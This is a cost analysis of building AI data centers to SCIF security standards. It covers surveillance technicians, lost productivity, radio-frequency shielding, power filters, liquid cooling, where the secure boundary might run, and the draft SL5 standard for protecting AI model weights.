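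On a small project, the site security manager may also have other duties, but a large project may need one full-time. Coastal International Security's *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule Catalog/Price List* (2015) lists a rate of $83.83 per hour for a program security manager in Huntsville, Alabama, or about $117 after inflation. At that rate, 18 months of full-time work would cost about $365,000, or $9 per square foot for a 40,000-square-foot SCIF.

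### Rules at home and abroad

The rules are much stricter abroad, where they also depend on the threat category.

| | United States | Abroad, Category III | Abroad, Categories I and II |
|---|---|---|---|
| General construction | US companies using US citizens or "US persons" | US companies using US citizens | Same as Category III |
| Finish work, such as closing up walls | No clearance | Secret clearance | Top Secret clearance |
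| Surveillance technicians | Only if the accrediting official requires them | From the start of SCIF construction or major utility work | Also during construction of adjacent public or administrative areas |
| Site guards | Optional | Required | Required; in Category I, cleared Americans protect the site |
| Share of general building materials the SCIF may take by random selection | No set limit | Up to 35% | Up to 25% |

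"US persons" include permanent residents and refugees, so an electrician with a green card can work on a SCIF in Texas. Someone on a temporary work visa doesn't qualify automatically, but the accrediting official can accept workers who aren't US persons if the plan includes extra precautions. For controlling access to US sites, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center suggests identity checks, random searches, vehicle inspections, barriers, and signs listing prohibited items. The plan may include any of these, but the specification doesn't require them all.

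Abroad, workers without clearances must provide biographical details and, where local law allows, fingerprints. Everyone on the site needs a badge. The accrediting official can relax some rules on a US military base, for example by letting foreign companies do the general construction or by replacing surveillance technicians with other precautions. The builder can also avoid the technicians by hiring contractors with Top Secret clearances.

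Securing materials adds to the cost of building abroad. If the site has an approved way to inspect an item, the builder can buy it from a US supplier and ship it normally, then inspect it and lock it up until workers need it. Other items have to travel under escort or in a container that reveals tampering. If the escort loses sight of an item in transit, the builder can't use it in the SCIF.

For ordinary materials, the builder can instead have someone with a clearance pick the SCIF's share at random from the general stock, so a saboteur can't predict which pieces will end up there. To get 1,000 sheets of gypsum board this way in a Category I country, the builder needs a stock of 4,000. This works for a small SCIF inside a large embassy, but not for a building that is nearly all SCIF, unless inspectors check the sheets individually.

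The storage rules would also be a problem for a large data hall abroad. Open storage is acceptable only if cleared Americans staff the host building around the clock or people cleared for SCI continuously occupy the SCIF. In Categories I and II, the head of the intelligence agency must also certify that open storage is necessary for the mission.

Readers can't learn much about these costs from public budgets. A country's threat category is classified Secret, and a document that links that category to a SCIF's location normally is too. An unclassified budget therefore doesn't show which column of the table applies to a foreign project.

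### What a surveillance team costs

Construction surveillance technicians check materials and watch workers for signs that someone is hiding a device or leaving a weakness. A simple estimate of their cost is:

surveillance cost = workers' hours on site × share observed × technician's hourly rate

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers uses observation levels of 25%, 12.5% and 9% for the three threat categories. The formula counts one hour of a technician's time for each observed hour of a worker's labor. If one technician can watch a crew of five, the cost of observation falls by 80%. The Corps doesn't say whether it meant one technician per worker or one per crew.

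These percentages also probably don't suit an American site. The Corps' worksheet refers to paragraphs in chapters 4 and 5 of the SCIF specification, which in the current version cover SCIFs abroad. Chapter 3, which covers sites in the United States, has no observation percentages.

No public audit seems to give the cost of construction surveillance for a completed SCIF, so the best evidence is a contract. In September 2025, the Navy hired a team of technicians to watch the construction of a secure building for a fighter wing in Lemoore, California. The building is a special access program facility rather than a SCIF, but the construction rules are equivalent. HigherGov's *N0017825D7796-N0024425F3016* (2025), an entry in a database of federal contracts, lists the cost as $994,300 for the first year and up to $1,370,103 over 18 months.

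HigherGov estimates that the contract employs about five people. If each works 2,080 hours a year, the Navy pays about $96 an hour for each worker in the first year, or $88 over the full 18 months. The headcount is the least reliable number in this calculation, particularly if HigherGov derived it from the contract's value.

Advertised wages suggest the true rate could be lower. ZipRecruiter's *Construction Surveillance Jobs* (2026) lists a technician's job in Washington, DC, at $23.75 to $29.25 an hour, less than a third of the Lemoore rate. Jobg8's *Construction Surveillance Technician (CST) Team Leader* offers $50 an hour for a more senior job in Redmond, Washington. Employers also pay for benefits, payroll taxes, training and supervision. Coastal's 2015 rates for its better-paid guards in the Washington area, which include most of these costs, were $42 to $47 an hour, or about $59 to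 $66 after inflation. A rate of $90 is therefore reasonable for a specialized team, but an owner might find one for $60.

At $90 per hour, watching 9% of a project with 100,000 hours of work would cost $810,000. Watching 12.5% would cost $1.1 million, and watching 25% would cost $2.3 million.

The formula works badly for small projects, because a team has to be on site whenever there is work to watch. In the Corps' example, the 7,500 square feet that become a SCIF cost about $2.7 million to build. If labor is 40% of that and a technician costs as much per hour as a construction worker, watching 9% of the work costs about $98,000. The Corps' factor for Category III gives nearly $950,000, which is close to the price of the Lemoore team for a year. The Corps may have priced a whole team rather than 9% of the hours.

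Larger contracts are harder to interpret because their reported values are ceilings on future orders, and treating those ceilings as spending would overstate the cost many times over. Defense Daily's *Contract Award* reports an agreement worth up to $148 million for construction security and escorts at government sites in the continental United States until April 2028. The first order was for only $2.0 million, and the money came from an operating budget, so it wouldn't appear in a construction budget. HigherGov (2025) lists a State Department contract for surveillance technicians with a ceiling of $36.3 million, of which the department had committed only $1.4 million by September 2025.

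Technicians may also be hard to replace at short notice. Hirebase's *Construction Surveillance Technician*, a job advertisement, calls for a Top Secret clearance with access to SCI, a polygraph, State Department certification, and at least three years' experience across two or more building trades. In May 2026, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, hired construction security technicians and other specialists without competitive bidding. The need was urgent because an agreement with another agency had not been renewed, according to Govly's *Award for Secure Facility Advisor and Construction Security Technician Services* (2026).

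### Time lost at the gate

Security also slows down the other workers on the site. A plumber who waits half an hour to be searched still gets paid for that time, and a concrete truck that arrives without the right paperwork can hold up a whole crew. These costs are harder to identify than the cost of a surveillance contract because the contractor includes them in the price of ordinary work.

The Department of Defense's *Supporting Facilities Unit Costs*, which summarizes the markups behind some prices in its 2026 pricing guide, assumes that labor and equipment are 85% as productive as normal on an active military base. A job that normally takes 85 hours therefore takes 100, which raises labor and equipment costs by about 18%.

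The department uses this factor to price supporting facilities, such as roads and utilities, and it would apply equally to an ordinary office on the same base. The premium for a SCIF on a base therefore includes only any further loss that the SCIF's own rules cause. For a commercial site, 85% is a rough guide to what might happen if the owner introduced restrictions like those on a base.

The only survey that breaks these losses down is small and old. For *191 National Business Park*, a student thesis presentation at Penn State, Prince (2005) asked construction professionals how much secure sites reduced their productivity. They reported average losses of 30% for material deliveries (answers ranged from 10% to 50%), 18% for worker availability, and 13% for communication, the last partly because of restrictions on drawings and email attachments. When Prince asked what caused the most trouble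 with schedules, deliveries came first and escorts second.

The average productivity loss for interior finishes was 57%, but one project's reported loss of 400% inflates it. Productivity can't fall by more than 100%, so that respondent was probably describing extra time. The percentages for the scheduling question are consistent with just 19 answers. The survey is decent evidence that deliveries and escorts cause problems, but it can't support a cost estimate. The losses also apply to separate activities, so they can't be added together.

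Escorts become more important once part of a site is in use. If a campus opens one hall while workers are still fitting out the next, the owner needs barriers between the two. Workers without clearances who enter the finished hall to repair a pump would normally need an escort. An escort paid $60 per hour adds $15 to the cost of each worker's hour when watching four workers, and $60 when watching only one. In the second case, the owner might do better to pay more for a plumber who already has a clearance.

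### Electricians and pipefitters

AI campuses need far more workers than older data centers did. Tolomia (2026), in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, reports that the data center company DataBank expected to need 4,000 to 5,000 workers at its Red Oak campus near Dallas, while its largest crews used to be about 750. The American construction industry was short of about 439,000 workers in November 2025, many of them in skilled trades such as electrical work and pipe laying. Data center jobs paid up to 30% more than typical construction jobs.

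An owner would have to pay that 30% for an ordinary data center too, so it isn't part of the SCIF premium. The premium includes only the extra pay needed to attract workers who meet the security rules. For general construction in the United States, that extra may be small, because citizens and permanent residents qualify without a clearance. It could be much larger if the accrediting official insists on cleared workers, because a contractor can't hire 500 electricians and have them cleared by the following month.

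Gate checks can also be expensive with so many workers. If 4,500 workers who cost $80 an hour each lose 15 minutes a day, the campus loses $90,000 a day, or $22.5 million over 250 working days. A commercial campus already checks badges, so only the additional minutes count. Even so, it would be worth paying for more gates and guards to shorten the line. Prince suggests a separate building on the site for all security processing.

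### Which work needs watching

For an AI campus, the most important decision is whether these rules cover all the work or only the SCIF. The table compares the two options for the hypothetical 20-megawatt data center, with a baseline of $200 million and 40,000 square feet of SCIF. It assumes labor makes up 30% of the baseline and costs $80 per hour, which gives 750,000 hours. It also assumes 20% of those hours go into the SCIF's perimeter and interior.

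| Extra cost | All work on the site | SCIF work only |
|---|---|---|
| Technicians observing 9% | $6.1 million | $1.2 million |
| Technicians observing 12.5% | $8.4 million | $1.7 million |
| Technicians observing 25% | $16.9 million | $3.4 million |
| Productivity of 85% | $10.6 million | $2.1 million |
| Pay 10% higher | $6.0 million | $1.2 million |

With technicians observing 9% of the work, the three kinds of cost total $22.7 million, or $567 per square foot of SCIF, if the rules cover the whole site. If the rules cover only the SCIF, the total is $4.5 million, or $113 per square foot. Lost time costs more than the technicians in both cases, so an owner who budgets only for a surveillance contract could miss most of the expense.

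The official rules favor the smaller scope. Even abroad, technicians start with the SCIF, major utilities and, in the more dangerous countries, adjacent areas. When workers without clearances install utilities abroad, technicians have to watch them fill the trenches and monitor the points where the lines enter the perimeter. Nothing in the rules suggests watching a crew pave the parking lot or assemble a distant substation.

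An existing concrete wall can also count as part of a SCIF's perimeter, and companies regularly put SCIFs in leased offices whose construction nobody monitored. An owner could therefore argue for building the data center's shell under normal commercial conditions and starting the stricter controls when interior work begins.

But the SCIF's share of the work could easily be more than 20%. If the outer walls of the data hall are also the SCIF perimeter, the slab, walls and roof may count as SCIF work, along with most of the power and cooling equipment inside. If SCIF work took 60% of the hours, the $4.5 million would become $13.6 million. Prefabrication might not avoid this cost. It moves work from a crowded site to a factory, but the specification applies to prefabricated SCIFs wherever they are made, and the accrediting official still has to approve them.

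The best check on these totals is the National Security Agency's estimates for two office buildings at Fort Meade, where the "special costs" of clearances and escorts added 1.3% and 2.3%. The $4.5 million is 2.3% of the data center's baseline, and the $22.7 million is 11%. The comparison is loose because the agency may have paid for surveillance from another budget and its estimates already assume construction prices around Fort Meade. Still, if an agency that secretive expected to add only 1% or 2%, 11% is probably too much for a commercial campus in the United States.

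Many projects should cost less than $113 per square foot. If the accrediting official requires no technicians and the campus already has fences, badges and guards, the owner may need little more than a security manager, extra checks around the data hall and a contractor who can keep ineligible workers out of the hall.

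## How each cost grows from an office suite to a GPU hall

An 18-month job needs the same site security manager whether the SCIF is an office suite or a GPU hall. A welded steel shield costs far more for the hall than for the suite, while the cost of power filters depends on how much electricity the computers draw, whatever the size of the room. An office SCIF's price per square foot is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a GPU hall, even if that price is accurate.

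### Five kinds of cost

| The cost grows with | Examples |
|---|---|
| The number of SCIFs | Construction security plan, primary door, alarm control unit |
| The length of the wall | Gypsum board, steel mesh, foil in the walls, most exits and their sensors |
| The area of floor and roof | Extra ceiling layers, the top and bottom of a shield |
| Power and cooling capacity | Power filters, sealed pipes, shielded vents |
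| Hours of labor | Surveillance technicians, escorts, time lost at the gate, higher pay |

Dividing each of these by the floor area gives the premium per square foot:

premium per square foot = F ÷ A + w × W ÷ A + r + p × M ÷ A + h × H ÷ A

Here A is the floor area of the SCIF and F is the fixed cost. W is the wall area, and w is its extra cost per square foot. The extra cost of floor and roof, r, is already per square foot of floor. M is the number of megawatts that cross the perimeter, and p is the extra cost per megawatt. H is the number of hours people work on the SCIF, and h is what security adds to the cost of each hour.

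The fixed cost per square foot falls fastest as a facility grows. Adamo Security's prices implied a fixed cost of about $123,000 per project, which is $123 per square foot in a 1,000-square-foot suite and $1.23 in a 100,000-square-foot hall. Spreading this cost over more space is most of what builders mean by economies of scale. Bryan Construction, for example, tells customers that the price per square foot falls as a SCIF gets larger because "amortization works in your favor".

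Under the assumptions used earlier for an AI campus, the labor term adds about $30 to each hour of work. Technicians who watch 9% of the work add about $8, lost time adds $14 and a 10% pay increase adds $8. The added cost per hour is higher on a very small job, because at least one technician has to be there all day.

### Walls, roofs and shields

A square SCIF with floor area A has four walls, each as long as the square root of A. If the walls have height t, then:

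wall area ÷ floor area = 4 × t ÷ √A

A 1,000-square-foot suite with 10-foot walls has 1.26 square feet of wall per square foot of floor. A 100,000-square-foot hall has only 0.25, even with 20-foot walls. A six-sided shield also covers the floor and ceiling, which adds 2 square feet of shielding per square foot of floor at any size.

The table shows the cost of both, assuming that a SCIF wall costs $10 more per square foot than an ordinary one and that welded steel costs $114 per square foot of enclosure. The $10 figure is probably high, and the $114 figure is the 1980 estimate adjusted for inflation.

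| Floor area and wall height | Wall per sq ft of floor | Six-sided shield per sq ft of floor | Extra wall cost per sq ft of floor | Welded shield per sq ft of floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 sq ft, 10 ft | 1.26 | 3.26 | $12.60 | $370 |
| 10,000 sq ft, 10 ft | 0.40 | 2.40 | $4.00 | $270 |
| 40,000 sq ft, 20 ft | 0.40 | 2.40 | $4.00 | $270 |
| 100,000 sq ft, 20 ft | 0.25 | 2.25 | $2.50 | $260 |

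From the smallest SCIF to the largest, the wall cost per square foot falls by 80% and the shield cost per square foot by 31%. Most of the fall in the shield cost comes before 10,000 square feet. Making a large hall larger reduces its shield cost per square foot by almost nothing, because nearly all of the shield is floor and roof.

A hall's shape has little effect on the size of its shield. A hall 100 feet wide and 1,000 feet long has 74% more wall than a square hall of the same area, but its shield is only 8% larger.

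Stacking the floors makes a much bigger difference. If both stories are inside one SCIF, the floor between them needs no shield. For a 329,000-square-foot facility with 20-foot stories, a shield would cover about 704,000 square feet on one level, or 2.14 square feet of shield per square foot of floor. On two levels, it would cover about 394,000 square feet, or 1.20 per square foot of floor. At $114 per square foot of shield, building on two levels would save $35 million of steel.

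The smaller shield alone doesn't justify building upward. JLL's *2026 average data center construction costs in the largest global markets* lists a 20% premium for multistory data centers in the Americas, or about $226 million on a 100-megawatt building at JLL's average price. An owner who already needs two stories, perhaps because land is short, still benefits from the smaller shield.

### Filters, pipes and liquid cooling

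All the power the computers use enters the hall as electricity and leaves as heat. Both cross the perimeter, so the number of openings depends on megawatts rather than square feet.

For three-phase power, the current in each phase is:

current = power ÷ (1.73 × voltage)

At 480 volts, 100 megawatts comes to about 120,000 amperes per phase. Carrying that current takes 300 feeders of 400 amperes, so a shielded hall would need at least 900 filters, one for each of the three phase conductors in a feeder. A second, redundant set of feeders would double that number. Bryan Construction warns that power filters can take up to a year to arrive, so a project that adds a shield late may have to wait for them.

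The designer can avoid most of these filters by bringing the power in at a higher voltage. At 13,800 volts, the current falls to about 4,200 amperes per phase, and 11 feeders would be enough. The filters would have to be rated for that voltage, and the transformers would have to go inside the shield, where they take up space, give off heat and need maintenance workers. It is hard to know which design costs less because neither kind of filter has public prices.

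AI halls may also need fewer redundant feeders than other data centers. *Data centre construction cost trends*, by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, notes that some AI data centers can tolerate interruptions that a cloud provider's customers would not. Model training can often restart from a saved copy, but a hall that answers analysts' questions during a crisis probably can't tolerate the same interruptions.

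Heat is easier to remove with water. Removing 1 megawatt with water that warms by 10°C takes about 24 liters per second. For 100 megawatts, with water moving at 7 feet per second, four pipes two feet wide would bring the water in and four more would take it out. The builder has to weld these eight pipes, plus any spares, to the shield, which is much less work than installing 900 filters. A few large pipes also need less welding than many small ones, because doubling a pipe's width quadruples the water it carries but only doubles the length of the weld around it.

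Removing the same amount of heat with the same temperature rise takes about 3,500 times as much air as water by volume. Cooling a 100-megawatt hall with outside air flowing through its vents at 500 feet per minute would require about 35,000 square feet of shielded vents for the intake and the same area for the exhaust. A square hall of 100,000 square feet with 20-foot walls has only about 25,000 square feet of wall, so the vents needed to cool a shielded hall at that density would not fit.

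Liquid cooling, which brings liquid to the chips themselves, needs only pipes through the perimeter, as does an air-cooled hall that recirculates its air. The main benefit of liquid cooling is that it lets an owner put more computers in the same space. According to Facilities Dive, JLL expects average rack power to triple to 45 kilowatts and 80% of new facilities to use liquid cooling. Per megawatt, a denser SCIF needs fewer square feet of wall, roof and shield, but just as many filters.

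### Labor follows the equipment

Labor hours depend partly on area, since somebody has to pour the slab and hang the gypsum board. In a data center, though, most of the work is on power and cooling. Turner & Townsend divide the construction cost of typical US data centers as follows:

| Part of the cost | Air-cooled | Liquid-cooled |
|---|---|---|
| Shell, core and architectural work | 14% | 9% |
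| Mechanical, including equipment | 22% | 33% |
| Electrical, including equipment | 54% | 48% |
| Contractor's site costs and fees | 10% | 10% |

Mechanical and electrical work makes up 81% of the cost of the liquid-cooled building. If crews install that equipment inside the SCIF, doubling the power nearly doubles the work hours that need escorts, checks or surveillance, even if the SCIF stays the same size.

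The $12 million premium for the hypothetical 20-megawatt data center was assumed to stay the same when the power doubled. If $4.5 million of that was security labor and it doubled too, the premium would rise to $16.5 million. The cost per megawatt would then fall from $600,000 to about $410,000, rather than to the $300,000 implied by a fixed premium. Denser halls would still cost less to secure per megawatt, but the cost would not fall in proportion to the increase in power.

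An expensive transformer may take no longer to install than a cheap one, so labor hours don't rise in exact proportion to spending. When the Department of Defense compares building costs across the country, it puts labor at 35% of the combined cost of labor, materials and construction equipment. The share is probably lower in a data center because so much of the money goes to manufacturers.

### What an ordinary data center costs

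As a baseline for the premium per megawatt, JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* gives a worldwide average cost of $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025 and forecasts $11.3 million for 2026. These prices cover the shell and core, which is the building with its power and cooling but without the servers. JLL's averages for individual markets assume a 50-megawatt, air-cooled building with a single tenant, and exclude land. Liquid cooling adds 10%.

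Turner & Townsend's 2025 prices are similar. The firm drew them from more than 300 live or recent projects in over 20 countries and adjusted them to represent an air-cooled building of 30 to 50 megawatts for one large cloud company. They exclude land, utility works, site works and professional fees, among other items listed in the firm's *Methodology*. The firm adds 7% to 10% for liquid-cooled buildings in the United States.

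RSMeans, a construction cost database owned by Gordian, lists prices per square foot in *The Cost of Building Data Centers in 2026* (2026). The figures are for one-story computer data centers and are meant for planning rather than detailed estimates, according to Building Design+Construction's *U.S. data center construction costs for 2026* (2026).

| Benchmark | Price |
|---|---|
| JLL, world average, 2026 forecast | $11.3 million per MW |
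| Turner & Townsend, Silicon Valley, 2025 | $13.3 million per MW |
| Turner & Townsend, Atlanta, 2025 | $9.9 million per MW |
| Turner & Townsend, Charlotte, 2025 | $9.5 million per MW |
| RSMeans, US average, first quarter of 2026 | $505 per sq ft |
| RSMeans, Palo Alto, first quarter of 2026 | $688 per sq ft |
| RSMeans, Austin and Dallas, first quarter of 2026 | $398 per sq ft |

RSMeans's average cost per square foot and JLL's average cost per megawatt agree only for a building with about 45 watts per square foot. A GPU building needs far more power per square foot. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Government Computing Facility* describes a planned classified building of about 329,000 gross square feet with 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. At 100 megawatts, that is about 300 watts per square foot. At JLL's price, the same building without SCIF requirements would cost $3,430 per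 square foot, almost seven times the RSMeans average of $505. Calculating the SCIF premium for this building as a percentage of the RSMeans average would therefore overstate that percentage almost sevenfold.

None of these prices includes the computers. JLL puts a tenant's technology fit-out for AI at up to $25 million per megawatt, while Facilities Dive, citing JLL's report, gives up to $30 million. Either way, the fit-out can cost more than twice as much as the building.

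### The Corps' factors on a 100-megawatt building

To turn a premium per square foot into a premium per megawatt, multiply by the floor area that each megawatt needs:

premium per megawatt = premium per square foot × square feet per megawatt

Based on its dimensions, the Oak Ridge building has 3,290 square feet per megawatt at 100 megawatts. The calculation below treats all of that space as SCIF and uses the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' factors for a large, shielded SCIF in the lowest threat category. It is an illustration from an office-based model, not an estimate for Oak Ridge.

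The office price in the Corps' example is $252.40 per square foot. Multiplying it by the factors of 1.40 for construction and 0.90 for security labor gives $353 and $227 per square foot. At 3,290 square feet per megawatt, construction costs $1.16 million per megawatt and security labor $0.75 million, for a total of $1.91 million.

These amounts need updating to 2026 prices. Turner Construction's *Turner Building Cost Index* (2026), from a building contractor unrelated to Turner & Townsend, tracks labor rates, productivity, material prices and competition in the US market. The index rose 72%, from an average of 902 in 2014 to 1552 in the second quarter of 2026, which raises the premium to $3.3 million per megawatt.

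The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers had already projected its office prices to October 2014, so adjusting them from 2012, the year of the bulletin, would count two years of inflation twice. The average for 2012 was 830, according to Turner Construction's *Turner Building Cost Index* (2025), and starting there would put the rise in costs at 87%.

The $252.40 price is also too high for a building this big, because it is for a 7,500-square-foot SCIF. The Army's office cost $201 per square foot at 65,000 square feet, and the largest size discount in the Department of Defense's current table would lower that to about $185. This correction reduces the premium to $2.4 million per megawatt.

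| 329,000 sq ft, 100 MW, 2026 prices | Total premium | Per megawatt | Share of JLL's $11.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shielded, $252.40 office price | $329 million | $3.3 million | 29% |
| Shielded, corrected for size | $241 million | $2.4 million | 21% |
| Same, highest threat category | $283 million | $2.8 million | 25% |
| Unshielded, corrected for size | $157 million | $1.6 million | 14% |

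The baseline should be higher because the building has two stories and would probably use liquid cooling. JLL's adjustments for those features would raise it from $11.3 million to about $15 million, and the $2.4 million premium would be 16% of that baseline. Including $25 million of computers and other technology would lower the premium's share to 6%.

The choice of office price affects the premium even more than the shield does. The Department of Defense's 2026 guidance lists an office price of $503, apparently in 2021 dollars. Using that price instead of the 2014 one, adjusted for size and updated with the same index, gives a premium of $4.5 million per megawatt. Military office prices rose much faster than general construction costs, so the lower figure is more believable.

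Density changes the result more than anything else. Keeping the same building and the size-corrected price but changing the power gives:

| Power | Sq ft per megawatt | Unshielded, per megawatt | Shielded, per megawatt | Shielded, share of $11.3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 16,450 | $7.9 million | $12.0 million | 107% |
| 70 MW | 4,700 | $2.2 million | $3.4 million | 30% |
| 100 MW | 3,290 | $1.6 million | $2.4 million | 21% |
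| 200 MW | 1,645 | $0.8 million | $1.2 million | 11% |

The same rules and walls can more than double the cost of a sparse building or add a tenth to the cost of a dense one. The 200-megawatt row understates the cost, though, because the Corps' model has no term for power and so leaves out the extra filters and hours of supervised electrical work.

The Frontier supercomputer draws 30 megawatts, and its cabinets cover a little over 7,300 square feet, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Super construction at super scale*. At that density, 100 megawatts of computers would fit in about 24,000 square feet, or 7% of the planned building. The rest of the building has to hold everything else, including the mechanical and electrical equipment, the offices and any room for growth.

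### Adding up the parts instead

The five terms can be used to check the Corps' model, since most now have at least a rough price. For the same 100-megawatt building with two 20-foot stories, welded steel would cost about $45 million. Walls and an extra roof layer at $10 per square foot, 30 doors at $50,000 each, and the fixed cost would together add about $4 million.

The cost of labor is harder to estimate. A building that costs $1.13 billion before any SCIF requirements would need about 2.5 million hours of SCIF work if labor makes up 30% of that cost, the labor rate is $80 an hour, and 60% of the hours count as SCIF work. Security at $30 for each of those SCIF hours would add $77 million.

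| Part of the premium | Corps' model | Sum of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Shielding | $73 million | $45 million |
| Other construction | $73 million | $4 million |
| Security labor | $94 million | $77 million |
| Total | $241 million | $126 million |
| Per megawatt | $2.4 million | $1.3 million |

The shielding figures are reasonably close, and would be closer for a one-story building, whose shield would cost about $80 million. The large difference is in other construction. The Corps allows $223 per square foot for soundproofing, doors and other items, which already looked generous for a brigade headquarters. That allowance also increases with floor area, although most of the real costs depend on the amount of wall.

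The sum of the parts leaves out the power filters. 900 filters would have to cost about $128,000 each to account for the whole gap between the two totals, which seems very unlikely.

The least certain figure in the estimate is the $77 million for labor. A commercial campus in the United States might avoid nearly all of it if the accrediting official requires little beyond the campus's usual security. The premium would then be about $50 million plus filters, or $0.5 million per megawatt, and steel would account for nine-tenths of that. Using foil on all six sides instead of steel would bring the premium under $10 million, less than 1% of the cost of the building, even if the foil cost five times the price assumed earlier.

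## How much of an AI data center would have to be a SCIF

The estimates so far took the area of the SCIF as given, but someone has to decide where its boundary runs. Moving the boundary can change the premium more than choosing a cheaper wall. In a data center of 100,000 square feet, the SCIF could cover the whole building, 40,000 square feet or 2,000.

The rules require every rack that handles SCI to be inside the SCIF, along with any screen where operators read it. Chillers, pumps, batteries and switchgear don't handle SCI, so they can be outside as long as the builder treats their pipes and cables where they cross the perimeter.

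ICD 705 covers facilities that intelligence agencies accredit for SCI. A commercial AI model isn't SCI, so a company that only wants to protect its own model from spies can put the boundary wherever it likes, or have none.

### Three boundaries on one campus

The comparison below again uses the hypothetical 20-megawatt data center, with its baseline of $200 million. The division of its floor space is an assumption. The generators, cooling towers and substation are outdoors and outside the SCIF in all three layouts.

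| Space | Area | Whole building | Halls and control rooms | Small secure rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data halls | 36,000 sq ft | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Control room | 2,000 sq ft | Inside | Inside | Outside |
| Rooms for keys, administration and maintenance | 2,000 sq ft | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| Indoor power and cooling plant | 45,000 sq ft | Inside | Outside | Outside |
| Offices | 8,000 sq ft | Inside | Outside | Outside |
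| Loading dock, storage and lobby | 7,000 sq ft | Inside | Outside | Outside |

One option is to accredit the whole building, which makes its outer wall the SCIF perimeter. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* suggests something similar, with fortress-like data centers modeled on SCIFs. Power can cross the outer wall at high voltage, so a shielded building would need far fewer filters. But the SCIF would also include a loading dock and 45,000 square feet of machinery, so the people who service the chillers and replace the batteries would need clearances or escorts.

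In the second layout, the SCIF boundary surrounds the halls and control rooms. Chilled water enters through pipes, and the mechanic can work on a pump in the plant room without entering the SCIF. The equipment that distributes coolant to the racks is inside, so some maintenance still needs cleared or escorted workers. An intruder in the plant room could shut down the halls without reading anything in them, so the owner may want to protect the plant, but it doesn't have to be a SCIF.

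The third layout has secure rooms only for encryption keys, administrators' workstations and repairs to opened servers. The halls meet a lower standard, such as those the think tank IFP lists in its *Compute in America* series: the Defense Department's CMMC Level 3 for contractors, the FedRAMP High baseline for cloud services, and FIPS 140-3 for encryption hardware. All of them concern sensitive but unclassified information, and IFP considers them incomplete protection against the most sophisticated attackers.

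This layout won't work for SCI, because the GPUs in the halls would process it unencrypted. It could work for a commercial model, but the small rooms protect less than they seem to. Each server's motherboard has a small management processor that lets administrators restart the server, change its startup settings and update its firmware remotely (Guo and Tomlinson, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, 2026). Locking the administration room doesn't stop someone in the hall from tampering with that processor.

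The next table uses the rough prices from earlier sections: $10 extra per square foot of wall and roof, $50,000 extra per door, $123,000 in fixed costs, $114 per square foot of welded steel, and $30 of security per hour of SCIF work. The three layouts have 20, eight and two perimeter doors. All 750,000 hours of construction labor count as SCIF work in the first layout, 20% in the second and 1% in the third.

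| | Whole building | Halls and control rooms | Small secure rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area of SCIF | 100,000 sq ft | 40,000 sq ft | 2,000 sq ft |
| Walls, roof, doors and fixed cost | $2.4 million | $1.1 million | $0.3 million |
| Security labor | $22.7 million | $4.5 million | $0.2 million |
| **Premium without a shield** | $25.1 million | $5.6 million | $0.5 million |
| Welded steel shield | $25.7 million | $10.9 million | $0.7 million |
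| **Premium with a shield** | $50.8 million | $16.5 million | $1.2 million |
| Per sq ft of SCIF, without and with a shield | $250 and $510 | $140 and $410 | $250 and $600 |
| Share of baseline, without and with a shield | 13% and 25% | 3% and 8% | 0.2% and 0.6% |

Without a shield, security adds $250 per square foot to the cost of both the smallest and largest SCIFs. The total premium therefore depends on the SCIF's floor area, and ranges from about $500,000 for the smallest to about $25 million for the largest.

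The totals leave out power filters and treat the small rooms as a single SCIF. Three separate SCIFs would add about $250,000 in fixed costs.

Most of the gap between the first two layouts is security labor. Electrical and mechanical work accounts for most of the labor hours on a data center, and in the second layout much of it happens outside the boundary. If the accrediting official applied the rules to the plant crews anyway, so that 60% of all hours counted, the second layout's unshielded premium would rise from $5.6 million to $14.7 million. If a lenient official instead required no security labor, accrediting the whole building without a shield would cost only $1.3 million more than accrediting the halls and control rooms.

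### The Security Level 5 draft

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) proposes detailed building rules for protecting the most capable AI models. It is a version 0.1 draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from AI companies, former government officials and data center operators.

Security Level 5 (SL5) means protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the world's most capable states. The attacker imagined in the draft has about 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

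The draft divides a site into *Red Zones* and *Black Zones*. Any system with network access to protected models or secrets has to be in a Red Zone, which the company builds to a subset of ICD 705. A Black Zone has no network path to them. The requirements for a Red Zone include:

- continuous walls, floor and ceiling, with Sound Group 3 or 4 soundproofing and normally no windows
- radio-frequency shielding, dedicated power conditioning and no wireless devices
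- alarms on every entry point and motion detection inside
- a vestibule with interlocking doors at every entrance and exit

Some of the draft's requirements are stricter than those for a real SCIF. The draft requires a shield in every Red Zone, while the Department of Defense (2023) normally requires none on a military base in the United States. The draft also requires interlocking doors in the vestibule, which a SCIF doesn't need. It gives guards five minutes to respond to an alarm in open storage, while a real SCIF with security in depth is allowed 15. The draft may leave out that allowance because it is a short summary of the rules.

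On the hypothetical campus, the Red Zone would be at least the 40,000 square feet of halls and control rooms. It would probably be larger, because any space where people can log in to the protected network is also a Red Zone. That would include the 8,000 square feet of offices if researchers can log in there. It would also include an office in San Francisco with an encrypted link to the campus, which the draft mentions as a possibility. A company with most of its researchers in a downtown tower could have more SCIF-style space there than at the data center.

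The power and cooling equipment can stay outside the SCIF, at least for now. The Task Force wants to protect the models' availability as well as their secrecy, and it lists shared power, cooling and fire suppression among its open questions.

The draft also hasn't settled how strong the shielding must be, which could affect cost more than anything else in it. It sets no attenuation for a Red Zone as a whole. Machines with direct access to a protected model's weights sit in an inner area, the *Weight Enclave*, in shielded racks that meet NSA 94-106. The appendix leaves open whether racks need to meet the full specification, and whether an enclave should be a rack, a room or a building. Depending on the answers, the hall might need expensive racks and a few hundred thousand dollars of foil, or a welded steel box for about $11 million.

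The facility requirements come with no cost estimate, but the Task Force does explain why a company should spend the money early. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from its host organization, the Institute for Security and Technology, states the group's goal that US labs be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of choosing to. A company can't design, build and test a steel enclosure around a working hall in that time.

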